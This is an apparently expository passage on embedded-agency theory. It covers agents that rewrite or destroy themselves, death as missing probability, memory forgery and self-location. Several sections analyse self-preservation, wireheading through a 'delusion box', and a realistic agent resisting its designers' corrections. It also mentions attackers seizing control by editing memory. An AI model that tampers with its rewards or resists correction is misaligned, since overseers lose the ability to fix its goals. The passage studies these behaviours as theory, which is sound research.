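*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) continues this line of work. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies agents that plan over several steps in problems with finitely many states. Its hypotheses combine a probability measure with a fixed offset, which makes them more general than plain sets of distributions. Its agents choose the plan with the best worst-case value.

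The bandit results leave largely open how much computation such agents need. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* did not settle when its algorithm could run efficiently, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) takes up that question. It contrasts robust bandits, where the learner must also discover the set of distributions, with the related problem of smoothed online learning, where the learner already knows the set and efficient methods exist, given a subroutine that solves an optimization problem.

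These results support physicalism's assumption that an agent can learn from experience even if its hypotheses leave part of the world undescribed, but they do not involve the bridge transform. Like AIXI, a bandit agent is separate from its environment, and it picks an option and receives a reward through a fixed channel. A corresponding theorem for physicalist agents would have to bound the regret of a program that may run in many places or in none, and whose losses depend on computations it may never observe.

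## First test: rewriting or destroying oneself

An agent that runs on a computer in its own world may find a way to change its program, for gain or by accident, or to erase it. In 2011 Orseau and Ring considered an offer, described in LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, that gives an agent a larger reward than it could get in any other way, but only if it rewrites itself into a simpleton that takes some default action forever. An agent that maximizes utility accepts. If it was wrong about the offer, it gets very little and can no longer correct the mistake.

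Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.6 per step as it is. As a simpleton, it would receive 1 per step if the offer is genuine and 0.1 if it is not. If p is the probability that the offer is genuine, the agent should accept when p + 0.1(1 − p) is more than 0.6, which is when p is above 5/9. Accepting can therefore be a sound choice for an agent that wants only reward, because it values its intelligence only for the reward it brings.

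### Reward seekers that act as if they only wanted to survive

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau put the agent's code inside the world, which can read and overwrite it, although an outside machine still executes it. They also give the agent a "delusion box", which can replace what the agent observes, including its reward, with anything the agent chooses. A reward-seeking agent sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. If the agent can earn an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box once it thinks the probability of having one is above 2/3.

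After that, only a change to its code can lower the agent's reward. Ring and Orseau compare this reward seeker with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step when its original code is in place and 0 otherwise. In their simplest case, the world can replace the reward seeker only with a simpleton that sets the box to show 0. The reward is then 1 exactly when the original code is in place, so both agents have the same utility and behave identically.

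Ring and Orseau argue this only for an agent that already knows its world, but they expect learning agents to end up the same way. The result also depends on what the simpleton does with the box. If it left the box showing 1, the reward seeker would lose nothing by being replaced and would have no reason to protect its code. This is what happens in the simpleton offer, so the same desire for reward can lead an agent either to protect its program or to let it be replaced.

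A survival agent can also become too cautious to learn. Suppose that whenever the agent takes action 0, the world deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. The agent eventually stops taking action 0, so it never finds out if the world later stops deleting programs. A knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses as possible, also protects its code, since it needs its intelligence to choose informative actions. But it learns nothing from survival alone, so it does not turn into a survival agent.

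### Old goals or new ones

Whether an agent rewrites itself depends on how it evaluates the result. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give each action two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the agent's next policy or next utility function. They then compare three ways of valuing an action a after a history h:

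$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(ha)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{t+1}+\gamma V^{\pi}\,\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}(ha)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,u_t+\gamma V_t^{\pi}\,\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}(ha)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,u_t+\gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\,\big]$$

u_t is the agent's present utility function, and u_{t+1} is the one it will have after the action. V is the value of what follows, calculated in the same way, and its subscript t means that V uses the present utility function for all later steps too. The superscript gives the policy the agent expects to follow later, either its present policy π or the newly installed policy π_{t+1}.

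Suppose the agent will score 0.6 by its present goals if it keeps its program. If it rewrites itself, it will score 1 by its new goals but only 0.1 by its present ones.

| Agent | Value of keeping the program | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent judges the future by the goals it will have then. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and types a command that sets its utility to 1 no matter what happens. After that, it no longer needs to win at chess and only has to make sure that nobody restores its old goals.

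The ignorant agent judges outcomes by its present goals but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever new program it installs. It therefore sees no difference between keeping its program and wrecking it, and may do either. Everitt and colleagues say that agents built on a dualist view of the world are typically ignorant. AIXI is one of them, because its formula assumes that it will take the best action at every later step.

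Only the realistic agent both predicts how it would behave after the change and judges that behaviour by its present goals. Hibbard proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues drop that requirement. They prove that if the starting policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every policy the agent later installs will choose equally good actions in the situations it actually reaches, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

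This stability has drawbacks. A realistic agent with badly specified goals will resist its designers' attempts to correct them. If its designers make it explore in ways that lower its expected utility, it may rewrite itself to stop exploring. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its percepts, for instance by altering the chessboard program to report a win.

The theorem does not cover the simpleton offer. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes does not depend on its modifications, whereas the offer rewards the agent for modifying itself. If we apply their definition anyway, outside the conditions of their theorem, a realistic agent whose present goal is reward accepts a genuine offer, because the offer is worth 1 by that goal. The agent refuses a change of goals because its present goals would suffer, and it gives up its intelligence when those goals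 would benefit.

### Death as missing probability

Although AIXI ignores changes to its program, it can assign a probability to its own death. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter, in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret a semimeasure's missing probability

$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha)$$

as the probability, in the environment ν, that the agent dies after taking action a. If no percept arrives, there is no new history for the agent to respond to, and it never acts again.

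Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove that, for an agent that maximizes expected reward, this kind of death is equivalent to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. The value of death is zero because the sum of rewards has no terms for the time after the percepts stop, not because anyone chose that value.

Death's value of 0 matters because it stays fixed when designers shift the other rewards. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can either earn 0.6 at every step or die at once. With rewards between 0 and 1, it prefers to live. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, living brings −0.4 per step and death still brings 0, so the agent kills itself. In the usual setting, where probabilities sum to 1, subtracting a constant from all rewards does not change the agent's decisions.

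Martin, Everitt and Hutter suggest that designers could exploit this by giving an agent negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it could improve itself much further. They admit that a suicidal agent would be dangerous in its own way, and that it is hard to give one a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

An agent that does not know its environment also has trouble learning how dangerous that environment is. Suppose one hypothesis gives a 10% chance of death at each step, and another makes the same predictions about percepts but with no risk of death. Each step the agent survives multiplies the weight of the risky hypothesis by 0.9 relative to the safe one. After 20 steps, its relative weight has fallen to about 12% of what it was, even if the risk was real all along. The agent can never observe its own death, the one event that would favor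 the risky hypothesis. Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove that, in any computable environment, AIXI's estimated risk of death on the path it follows goes to zero. AIXI may still believe that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

This gives AIXI a partial answer to the anvil problem. Under some of its hypotheses, percepts stop when the anvil lands, and AIXI expects no further reward. Orseau makes the related point in MIRI's interview that a dualist agent can foresee an anvil crushing its sensors and limbs, because they belong to its environment even if its brain does not. Neither idea helps when the agent's program is rewritten. Percepts then continue, but a different program responds to them, and AIXI has no hypothesis in which that happens.

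### Space-time embedding: the designer keeps score

In Orseau and Ring's definition, a rewrite is simply one more change in the contents of the agent's memory, and the definition judges only the starting program. The utility function belongs to the designer, so the goals that a program adopts later have no effect on its score. In the example with three kinds of agent, a starting program that keeps its goals scores 0.6 and one that rewrites them scores 0.1. The designer should therefore install the program that keeps its goals. (The verdicts here follow from the formula; Orseau and Ring do not work through these cases.)

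This agrees with the realistic agent's choice, but the program need not reason about its goals. A program too crude to find its own source code would also pass. The definition handles accidents in the same way. Suppose each copy of the code has an independent 10% chance of being ruined by damage. Three copies that decide by majority vote would then fail only 2.8% of the time. The designer should install all three if they fit within the length limit and no better program fits.

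Death has no fixed penalty either, because the utility function can still score the world after the agent is gone. If the designer wants as many live cells as possible anywhere on the grid, the best starting program may be one that bursts into live cells and destroys itself. The same program may score close to 0 if she wants a particular pattern to survive. Likewise, a program that accepts the simpleton offer does well if utility measures the reward written in the agent's memory, and badly if it measures whether the original code is intact.

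Missing probability can still affect the ranking. Orseau and Ring recommend a universal semimeasure for ρ. Because ρ describes the world and the agent together, the missing probability would here represent the end of the world's whole history. Such an ending is the worst outcome with their utilities, which lie between 0 and 1, but it would be the best if utilities lay between −1 and 0.

### Predicting one's own breakdown

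Joint AIXI and reflective AIXI plan ahead as AIXI does, so they are also ignorant agents, even though reflective AIXI's hypotheses include worlds with exact copies of itself. An agent that predicts its own later actions can do better. Self-AIXI and Wyeth's evidential agent can both predict that a rewrite would change their behaviour, and they judge the rewrite by the rewards they expect from the world, whatever goals the new program has. If they predict correctly, they value the rewrite at 0.1 and refuse it.

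Wyeth studies accidental changes with a corruption function f. If the policy π intends action a after history h, then f(a′ | h, a) is the probability that the agent's hardware carries out a′ instead. The agent's actual behaviour is

$$(f\circ\pi)(a'\mid h)=\sum_a f(a'\mid h,a)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

Heat, radiation or an engineer's electrode can change an action in this way. Researchers call these routes side channels because they bypass the agent's official inputs and outputs.

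Suppose the robot at the nuclear site earns 1 for careful work in a contaminated room, 0.5 for staying outside, and 0 for ruining the job, which radiation makes it do 70% of the time it is in the room. In AIXI's record, careful work was always rewarded and ruining the job never was. AIXI therefore values entering the room at 1 and goes back in, while Wyeth's evidential agent values it at 0.3 and stays outside.

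Wyeth and Hutter also have a version of AIXI that avoids the room without predicting its own actions. At every step, their "hardened" AIXI recalculates what it would have chosen at each earlier step and uses those choices in place of the recorded actions. In this revised history, it chose careful work every time and the environment spoiled the result in 70% of cases. AIXI can therefore learn the radiation's effect as a fact about the environment.

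The same approach can give the agent a reason to avoid anvils if it has first experienced harmless disruptions. Engineers could briefly disturb its processor and let it watch its arm move incorrectly. A simple hypothesis that fits these episodes is that physical damage to the processor interferes with the agent's movements, which implies that an anvil would interfere permanently. Even then, the agent does not represent its choices as something the processor computes.

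The two designs behave differently if somebody crosses the robot's wires, so that choosing left moves it right and vice versa. Hardened AIXI learns to choose right to go left. Wyeth's evidential agent records its actual movements, so it still associates moving left with good results, and it chooses left and moves right. Wyeth finds this acceptable because he thinks a decision theory should identify the action an agent wants, assuming it has control. But hardened AIXI is clearly better protected against damaged hardware.

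Wyeth reports a limited guarantee for the evidential agent under noisier kinds of damage. It requires that a program with access to the reflective oracle can compute the environment, the policy and the corruption, and that the corruption leaves every action at least a fixed minimum chance of being taken. Under these conditions, the agent's estimates approach the true values of its actions, including the effects of the damage, and its choices become nearly optimal.

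The guarantee covers damage that recurs, so it offers little help with a permanent rewrite, which the agent can try only once. The agent must predict the result from simplicity or from what happened to similar machines. It may also be too pessimistic and turn down an upgrade it would have used well.

These agents also lose AIXI's way of representing death. If a hypothesis stops producing percepts when the anvil lands, the reflective oracle supplies percepts for the time afterwards, and their rewards could be high or low. Death is certain to count as a loss only in hypotheses that explicitly output low rewards from then on.

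Normalization causes a similar problem for joint AIXI. It improves the agent's predictions about percepts, but it also removes the risk of death from the agent's value calculations. Wyeth and Hutter needed it to prove that joint AIXI's prior learns deterministic environments. Suppose that after some action a percept arrives with probability 0.01, always with a reward of 1, and that otherwise the agent dies. Without normalization, the action is worth 0.01 for that step. Normalization divides the percept's probability by itself, which raises the value to 1, so the agent prefers a 99% risk of death to a safe reward of 0.6. Both points are inferences from the definitions.

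### Logical self-trust and the changed successor

An agent that demands proof before it changes anything has the opposite problem. Because of Fallenstein and Soares's Löbian obstacle, it may reject even a harmless successor. Logical inductors don't need a proof to trust their later beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a self-trust theorem, which in simplified form is

$$\mathbb{P}_n\big(\varphi_n\wedge[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p]\big)\;\gtrsim\;p\cdot\mathbb{P}_n\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p\big)$$

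Here f(n) is a later day, and the symbol ≳ allows an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. In words, if the inductor supposes that it will later give φ_n a probability above p, then it already gives φ_n a probability of at least about p under that supposition. (The full theorem replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one, for the same reason that traders' orders must vary continuously.)

A trade shows roughly why this must be true. Suppose "the later price of φ_n is above 90 cents" costs 40 cents today, and "φ_n is true and its later price is above 90 cents" costs only 20 cents. By the theorem, the longer sentence should cost at least 36 cents. A trader can buy one share of it for 20 cents and sell 0.9 shares of the shorter one for 36 cents, gaining 16 cents. If the later price is 90 cents or less, both holdings become worthless. If it is higher, the trader can sell the longer sentence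 for at least the 90 cents owed on the shorter one. A market that kept making this mistake would lose money without limit.

The last step works because the trader sells in the same market at a later date. Now suppose a rewrite will replace the inductor with a different program Q. The trader cannot sell its shares at Q's prices, so the argument fails. The self-trust theorem covers only a program that keeps running and learning, so it gives the inductor no reason to trust Q. The inductor can still learn to trust Q from Q's record, if Q has made many forecasts that traders can consult and that deduction has since settled. But a theorem about the long run doesn't determine how much to trust an untested successor on a particular day.

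Nor does the theorem cover erasure. A sentence about the price on day f(n) concerns what a program would output, and it is true or false whether or not any machine is left to run the program. An inductor could therefore trust its prices for next year while an anvil hangs over its computer. To take the anvil into account, it needs separate beliefs about the machine, and it needs a decision rule before it can act on them. If it chooses by conditional prices, an upgrade that it never tries is like the box that nobody opens. (These limits follow from the form of the theorem; Garrabrant and colleagues do not apply it to physical damage.)

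### Physicalism: which program still runs

A physicalist agent identifies itself with its program G, and it exists wherever the universe runs G. Its loss function stays the same whatever program it installs, so a physicalist that cares about paperclips judges a rewrite by the paperclips. In the example it compares 0.1 with 0.6 and refuses, as the realistic agent does. (Kosoy and Appel do not discuss the cases in this part; the verdicts follow from their definitions.)

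If the agent is selfish and wants the universe to run G on inputs that describe rewards, it refuses the simpleton offer even when it is certain that the offer is genuine. Accepting would mean that the simpleton's program receives those inputs and nothing in the world depends on G's response to them. The universe would no longer run G on those inputs, so the rewards would have no value to the agent.

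The agent survives being rewritten as a faster program G⁺ if it has proved that G⁺ always gives the same output as G. Its hypotheses then exclude every list of outputs in which the two programs differ, so if the robot's movements depend on G⁺, they also depend on G, and the bridge transform counts both as running. If the agent only suspects that the programs agree, some list in which they differ remains possible, and G may not count as running after the change.

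Erasing one copy of the agent is no loss to it if another copy still receives the same inputs, since only whether the universe runs G matters. Under the monotonicity principle, erasing the last copy can never be good in itself. The agent may accept that erasure to get other computations to run, but it cannot choose erasure to escape pain, a choice that Ogren's repaired transform does allow.

### Where the verdicts conflict

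The genuine simpleton offer separates the theories most clearly. A realistic reward seeker accepts it, and so does a self-predicting agent that expects the promised rewards to arrive. A selfish physicalist refuses, and in space-time embedding the answer depends on what the designer's utility function measures. All of them can agree that a simpleton will run in the robot and collect rewards, but they value those rewards differently. A reward seeker values any rewards that reach the robot, while the selfish physicalist values them only if its own program receives them.

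The theories also disagree about a future in which every reward is negative. An agent that treats missing probability as death, and knows its environment, chooses to die because death counts as zero reward. Normalization removes that reason, and Kosoy and Appel's original physicalist agent cannot have it. These results don't establish which attitude to death is rational. The first depends on where the designers set zero on the reward scale, the second on a correction made for prediction, and the third on what the agent can infer from a coarse description of the world.

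An upgrade that is probably good raises another conflict. Suppose a new program would earn 0.9 by the agent's present goals instead of 0.6, but nobody can prove it. A designer who expects this should install a starting program that takes the upgrade. An agent that demands proof refuses it. A self-predicting agent takes it if similar machines have done well with similar upgrades. A physicalist considers the worst outputs its hypotheses allow for the new program, and also refuses if any would be disastrous. It might change its mind after running the new program on test inputs, since each result rules out some possible outputs.

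Finally, suppose engineers move a robot's program to a new computer, with its memory intact, and melt down the old one. Under AIXI, nothing has changed, because the percepts continue. Nothing has changed for a physicalist either, because the universe still runs G. But if a designer's utility function depends on a pattern in the old computer's memory cells, the agent has died by that measure, and the designer should have installed a program that would resist the move.

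## Second test: memories the environment can alter

The robot whose program moved to a new computer kept its memory. Suppose instead that the engineers leave its program alone and edit its memory, so that it has a false record of its past. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring ask whether even an agent with unlimited computing power could notice the edit.

In their model, the world supplies the agent's entire memory again at every step. The memory m_t looks like an ordinary history of actions and observations, and the agent treats it as one. The world cannot change the agent's program, so any mistake the agent makes comes from its memory.

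### Checking the record

An agent's memories are true if they meet two conditions, and counterfeit otherwise. First, the memory at step t has exactly t − 1 entries, one for each earlier step. Second, each memory is the beginning of every later one, so entries never change or disappear.

An agent can sometimes prove that its record is counterfeit. Its policy π is a fixed rule that breaks ties in a fixed way, so the agent can feed the recorded observations into π and check whether it would have taken the recorded actions:

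$$\dot a_{1:k}=\pi(\dot o_{<k})$$

The dots mark entries that the world may have altered. Suppose an agent always presses the left button after a green light and the right button after a red one. If its record shows a green light followed by the right button, the record is false. But if the world also changes the green light to red, the false record fits the agent's rule. An altered record also fits the rule if the world changes only observations that made no difference to the agent's actions.

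However complex its behaviour, an agent can fail to detect that the world has altered its memory. Orseau and Ring show this with a world that never has to forge an action. It lets the agent act for, say, ten steps and records them correctly. It then deletes the last five entries, changes the observation in the last remaining entry, and continues from there. No recorded action came after the changed observation, so the record passes the check. After 1,000 steps the agent remembers about 500, and the world has altered its memory about 100 times.

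The environment has also received the agent's responses to two different observations at the same point, although the agent remembers only one of those observations. An interrogator with this power could try a threat, erase the memory of it, and then try a bribe.

### Forging a whole life

An agent with a trustworthy watch could detect this trick, because 500 entries cannot cover 1,000 steps. To fool such an agent, the environment must supply a record of the right length, which requires computing what the agent would have done in situations it never faced. Orseau and Ring argue, without a formal proof, that the environment can deceive some agents this way forever but not others, depending on what the agent wants.

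A prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next observation. Consider two honest worlds, one that always shows 0 and one that always shows 1. In each, the agent makes only finitely many mistakes, and after some step T an ordinary program can compute its behaviour. No program may be able to compute its first T actions, but there are only finitely many of them, so a program can simply contain them as a list. Some computable world therefore has both lives available. After step T, it can switch the agent's memory at every step between a life of zeros and a life of ones, and both records pass every check. (The argument shows that such a world exists, not that anybody could find it.)

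Reward-seeking agents such as AIXI can be deceived in the same way, because in some worlds they stop exploring and settle into behaviour that a program can compute. Designers could make the agent explore more, but to do well it must still spend a growing share of its time exploiting what it knows. The deception still works if the world can predict those times. Encrypting the record does not help in general either, because in many worlds the agent cannot control what the world writes in its memory.

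A knowledge-seeking agent is harder to fool because no program can keep predicting its actions. If one could, there would be two worlds that respond identically to the predicted actions and differently to all others. The agent would never take the other actions, so it would never find out which world it was in. This contradicts Orseau's earlier result that the agent's beliefs converge to the truth. Even changing yesterday's observation requires the world to supply the action the agent would have taken after the changed observation. Orseau and Ring conclude that a world can alter this agent's memory only finitely often before a record fails the check.

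They acknowledge a gap in the argument. A world might turn one consistent record into another by a simple rule, such as swapping every 0 and 1, without predicting anything. That particular swap fails because the agent's first action is always the same, but they do not exclude every such rule. The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because "finitely often" sets no limit on the number of alterations, and a single alteration can replace an entire life.

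Orseau and Ring suggest that editing an advanced system's memory, like setting its goals, might be a particularly effective way to change its behaviour. If they are right, engineers could correct a system by editing its memory, and an attacker could take control of one the same way.

### Why an agent may need a coin

So far the agent has followed a deterministic policy. Orseau and Ring prove that in some worlds every deterministic agent does worse than one that acts at random. Suppose the agent can take action A or B, and its memory holds only the latest observation, either "no reward" or "reward". The world works as follows.

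1. At step 1, it ignores the agent's action and sets the memory to "no reward".
2. At step 2, it notes which action the agent takes and again sets the memory to "no reward".
3. At every later step, it compares the agent's action with the one from step 2. If they are the same, it gives no reward and sets the memory to "no reward". If they differ, it gives a reward of 1 and sets the memory to "reward".

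A deterministic policy always takes the same action when the memory is the same. Whichever action it takes at step 2, A or B, it takes again at step 3, because the memory is "no reward" both times. The actions match, so the world gives no reward and sets the memory to "no reward" again. This repeats at every later step, so the agent earns 0 forever. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step differs from its step 2 action half the time and earns 1/2 on average.

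*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* gives the random agent's average reward as 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of possible actions, and Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats the figure. This is correct only for two actions. The random agent repeats its step 2 action with probability 1/|A| and earns a reward whenever it does not, so its average is 1 − 1/|A|. With ten actions, that is 0.9 instead of 0.1. The theorem still holds with the corrected figure, but the random agent's advantage grows with the number of actions instead of shrinking.

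A fair coin is not the best policy here. Suppose the agent takes A with probability 0.9 when its memory is "no reward", and always takes B when its memory is "reward". With probability 0.9 it took A at step 2. It then repeats A for about ten steps on average before it happens to take B. This earns a reward, its memory changes to "reward", and it takes B and collects the reward at every step from then on. In the other 10% of cases it took B at step 2 and earns about 0.47 per step. Its long-run average is therefore

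$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0.47\approx 0.95$$

Moving the probability of A closer to 1 raises the average towards 1, but at exactly 1 the agent is deterministic and earns nothing. So the agent may need very little randomness, but it cannot do without it. (These figures follow from the definition of the world; Orseau and Ring consider only the uniformly random policy.)

The coin partly substitutes for a memory. An agent with a reliable clock could earn the full reward without randomness by taking A at step 2 and B at every later step. Without a clock or a memory, only chance can make its later actions differ from its earlier one. The agent needs a physical source of randomness, because if a random-number generator kept its seed in the same memory, the world would reset the seed too.

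Orseau and Ring compare the result to game theory, where a player often has to randomize to avoid being predictable. Hibbard ran experiments in which programs played the coin game matching pennies and used tables to learn each other's habits. A program's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one program took all the resources and the other never recovered. The contest became stable when the programs chose randomly more often. A player who chooses heads and tails with equal probability wins half the games against any opponent. A world that can read an agent's memory and run its program is an opponent with far greater resources than the agent.

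Randomness also makes forgeries harder to detect. An agent that chooses each action by tossing a fair coin could have taken any sequence of actions, so it can never prove from the actions that its record is false. If an agent instead takes action A with probability 0.9 and B otherwise, a record of ten Bs in a row has a probability of one in ten billion, which is strong evidence of tampering but not proof. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent with a random policy should check its past.

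### Designing for tampering

A policy can allow for tampering from the start. Orseau and Ring define the best random policy as the one with the highest average value over all worlds ν, where each world's value satisfies

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid m)\sum_{o}\nu(o\mid ha)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(o)+V^{\pi}_{\nu}(hao)\big]$$

Here h is the true history, m is whatever memory the world has given the agent, o is the world's next output, which becomes the agent's next memory, and γ_t is the weight of step t. The agent's action depends only on m, while the world's response depends on all of h. AIXI's formula uses the same history for both.

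The difference matters if a robot learns a code today that will open a door tomorrow. Opening the door is worth 1. The robot can carve the code into a wall at a cost of 0.05, and there is a 50% chance that the world will erase today's entries from the robot's memory overnight. Relying on memory has an expected value of 0.5, while carving the code has an expected value of 0.95 because the robot can read it off the wall tomorrow. A policy that is best by Orseau and Ring's definition therefore carves the code if no other plan is better.

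The definition evaluates a policy before the agent's life begins. An agent partway through its life, whose only information is m, would also need to know how likely each world was to produce m, without knowing what time it is. This is a problem of self-location, and Orseau and Ring's proposed solution is discussed under the third test.

To Hibbard, an agent whose whole memory can be altered seems to be in a hopeless position. He finds it more realistic to assume that the agent also has a small secure memory, which the environment can neither read nor change. The agent could keep a secret key there and use it to compute a message authentication code, a short tag, for each record in its ordinary memory. A forger without the key cannot produce the right tag for an altered record. Checking the tags does not require recalculating past actions, so the method also works for an agent that acts at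 random.

Tags would expose a changed observation, but the world could still delete recent entries and restore an older record with its original, valid tag. This is a general weakness of such tags, applied here to Orseau and Ring's forgetful world. The agent could detect the deletion by also keeping a count of its entries in the secure memory. Hibbard notes that the agent would then have a reason to protect its secure memory. The proposal is sensible engineering, but it gives a small part of the agent the same protection from the world that a dualist agent is assumed to have.

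### Agents that trust their history

Orseau and Ring included memory tampering in their definition of space-time embedded intelligence. The conclusions below about the other theories are inferences from those theories' definitions.

AIXI can cope with some false memories. Its hypotheses include worlds in which a camera was fooled at step 3, and these predict the same record as a world in which somebody forged the entry for step 3. But AIXI has no hypothesis in which tomorrow's record will lack something that is in today's. Its formula lets tomorrow's choice depend on the whole history, so a copy of something it already knows can never help. It therefore values relying on its memory at 1 and carving the code into the wall at 0.95, so it chooses to rely on its memory.

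Joint AIXI and reflective AIXI plan the same way. Reflective AIXI can randomize, but only between actions it values exactly equally. In the world that resets its memory, it never accumulates the evidence that could lead it to randomize.

Agents that predict their own actions may do a little better. Wyeth's evidential agent might carve the code if it predicts that it will enter the wrong one tomorrow. But it would have to learn this from earlier failures, and the world may have erased its memory of those too. Meulemans and colleagues show that their agents' predictions converge by using a theorem about a single history that only grows. The theorem does not apply if the world keeps replacing the record, even if the true universe has positive weight.

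Because Self-AIXI predicts its own actions, forged memories can also mislead it about how it will behave. Suppose it gives equal weight to two policies, a careful one that does good work with probability 0.9 and a clumsy one that does so with probability 0.1. Somebody inserts three false entries in which the agent ruined a job. The odds are now 729 to 1 in favour of the clumsy policy, so the agent expects to do good work with a probability of about 0.1. It turns down a job with a reward of 1 for good work and takes a guaranteed reward of 0.5, although it would have done the job well. AIXI, which does not doubt its later choices, would take the job.

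Wyeth and Hutter's hardened AIXI recalculates its past actions, so forged actions cannot mislead it, but forged percepts still can. Orseau and Ring's check uses the same calculation. When a recorded action differs from the calculated one, Orseau and Ring conclude that the record is false, because they assume that the agent's program is safe. Hardened AIXI instead concludes that something interfered with its action, because it assumes that the record of its percepts is safe. If the world can alter both program and memory, the mismatch shows only that one of them failed, and Orseau and Ring recognize that their check then no longer works.

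### Forged prices and forged theorems

A logical inductor relies on two stored lists, past prices and the theorems proved so far. It still meets the logical induction criterion even if the environment alters prices on any finite number of days. If the environment keeps altering prices forever, traders may be able to profit from the errors without limit, and the guarantees no longer hold.

A single forged theorem can do more damage. If somebody adds 1 + 1 = 3 to the list, deduction will also produce the theorem that 1 + 1 is not 3, and from then on no assignment of truth values agrees with the whole list. No plausible world remains in which a trader could gain anything further, so no trader can exploit the market. Any prices then satisfy the criterion, so it no longer guarantees anything about the reasoner's beliefs.

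But a reasoner that stores its proofs can recheck its mathematical memories. If arithmetic is consistent, a false entry such as 1 + 1 = 3 has no valid proof, so a reasoner whose proof checker is intact can detect the entry and delete it. It has no comparable way to check a stored observation. If the world changes the symbol for yesterday's observation, the inductor will form well-behaved beliefs from a false report.

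### Scoring programs, and running one on false inputs

In space-time embedding, the world can write to the agent's memory at any time, and a program's score already includes whatever follows. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent that does not recognize that the world may alter its memory may tend towards very risky behaviour, and their definition penalizes such an agent to the extent that its behaviour lowers utility. A designer who knows about the overnight erasures should install a program that carves the code. If she thinks the world may reset the agent's memory, she should prefer a program that randomizes when its memory matches the reset state and otherwise acts normally. This costs little in an honest world, where that memory would occur only once. (Since the world runs the program, it must also supply the randomness.)

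A physicalist agent evaluates what its program G does on every input the universe gives it, whether or not the input is a true record. If its hypothesis describes the memory cells and the risk of erasure, it can work out that tomorrow the universe may run G on an old record, together with whatever is on the wall, so it carves the code into the wall. But Kosoy and Appel's definition counts a policy's prescriptions only for histories that the agent could have reached through its own choices, which is in effect Orseau and Ring's check. If a record contains actions that G would not have taken, the definition leaves G's response open and uses the worst case.

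The result about deterministic policies also applies to a physicalist agent. G is a program that returns one action for each input, so in the world that resets its memory, it repeats its step 2 action forever. Even if the agent understands this, it cannot do better unless one of its available actions is to choose by flipping a physical coin.

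## Third test: working out where and when one is

A robot with an erased memory may not know what day it is, and a robot that engineers have copied may not know which copy it is. Even a perfect description of the world leaves both questions open. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, uses a deliberately absurd theory to illustrate the problem. Joining the whole numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) produces an endless string that contains every finite string of bits. If our universe is finite, the endless string therefore contains a complete recording of it.

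The program that prints this string is much shorter than any theory of physics, but an observer can't use the string to predict anything, because every possible continuation of what she has seen so far occurs somewhere in it. If she knew that she was at the centre of the pattern 001011011, she could predict 0010 to her left and 1011 to her right. But to find the recording of our universe in the string, she would first have to spell out the whole recording.

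### The price of an address

Hutter therefore counts the observer's position as part of the theory. A complete theory consists of a program q that generates a universe and a program s that extracts from it what one observer sees, such as the feed from a particular camera. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen so far, one should choose the pair with the smallest total

$$\text{Length}(q)+\text{Length}(s)$$

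The absurd theory has a tiny q but an enormous s, so it loses. For ordinary theories, s is short. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so if they are listed by age, about 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more bits, and one person among seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111. He guesses that a program for known physics would fill ten pages, or 160,000 bits, and might shrink to a tenth of that. Even then, the address adds less than 1%. Astronomers could therefore move the Earth away from the centre of the universe, because this shortened the laws by far more bits than it added to the address.

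AIXI automatically counts the information needed to locate the agent in a world, because each hypothesis includes the rule for reading percepts off a simulated world, and that rule adds to the hypothesis's length. The same is true of joint AIXI and reflective AIXI.

### One copy or a hundred

Suppose two worlds have equally short programs, but one contains a single copy of the agent and the other contains 100 copies with identical histories. The agent wants to know how likely it is to be in the world with 100 copies.

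If the program for the crowded world finds all the copies and then picks one by number, the number costs log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Each of the 100 locations then has a hundredth of the weight of the single location in the other world, so together they weigh exactly as much. The crowded world gains nothing from its crowd, and its probability is 1/2. (A program can't contain a fraction of a bit, but giving 28 copies 6-bit numbers and the other 72 copies 7-bit numbers produces the same total.)

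More generally, let s_i be the number of bits that it takes to point to copy i, beyond what it takes to point to the single copy in the other world. Then

$$P(\text{crowded})=\frac{S}{1+S},\qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^{100}2^{-s_i}$$

The answer depends heavily on these costs:

| Extra cost of pointing to a copy | Combined weight S | Probability of the crowded world |
|---|---|---|
| None for any copy | 100 | 99% |
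| None for one copy, 6.6 bits for each of the others | 1.99 | 67% |
| 6.6 bits for each copy | 1 | 50% |
| 10 bits for each copy | 0.10 | 9% |

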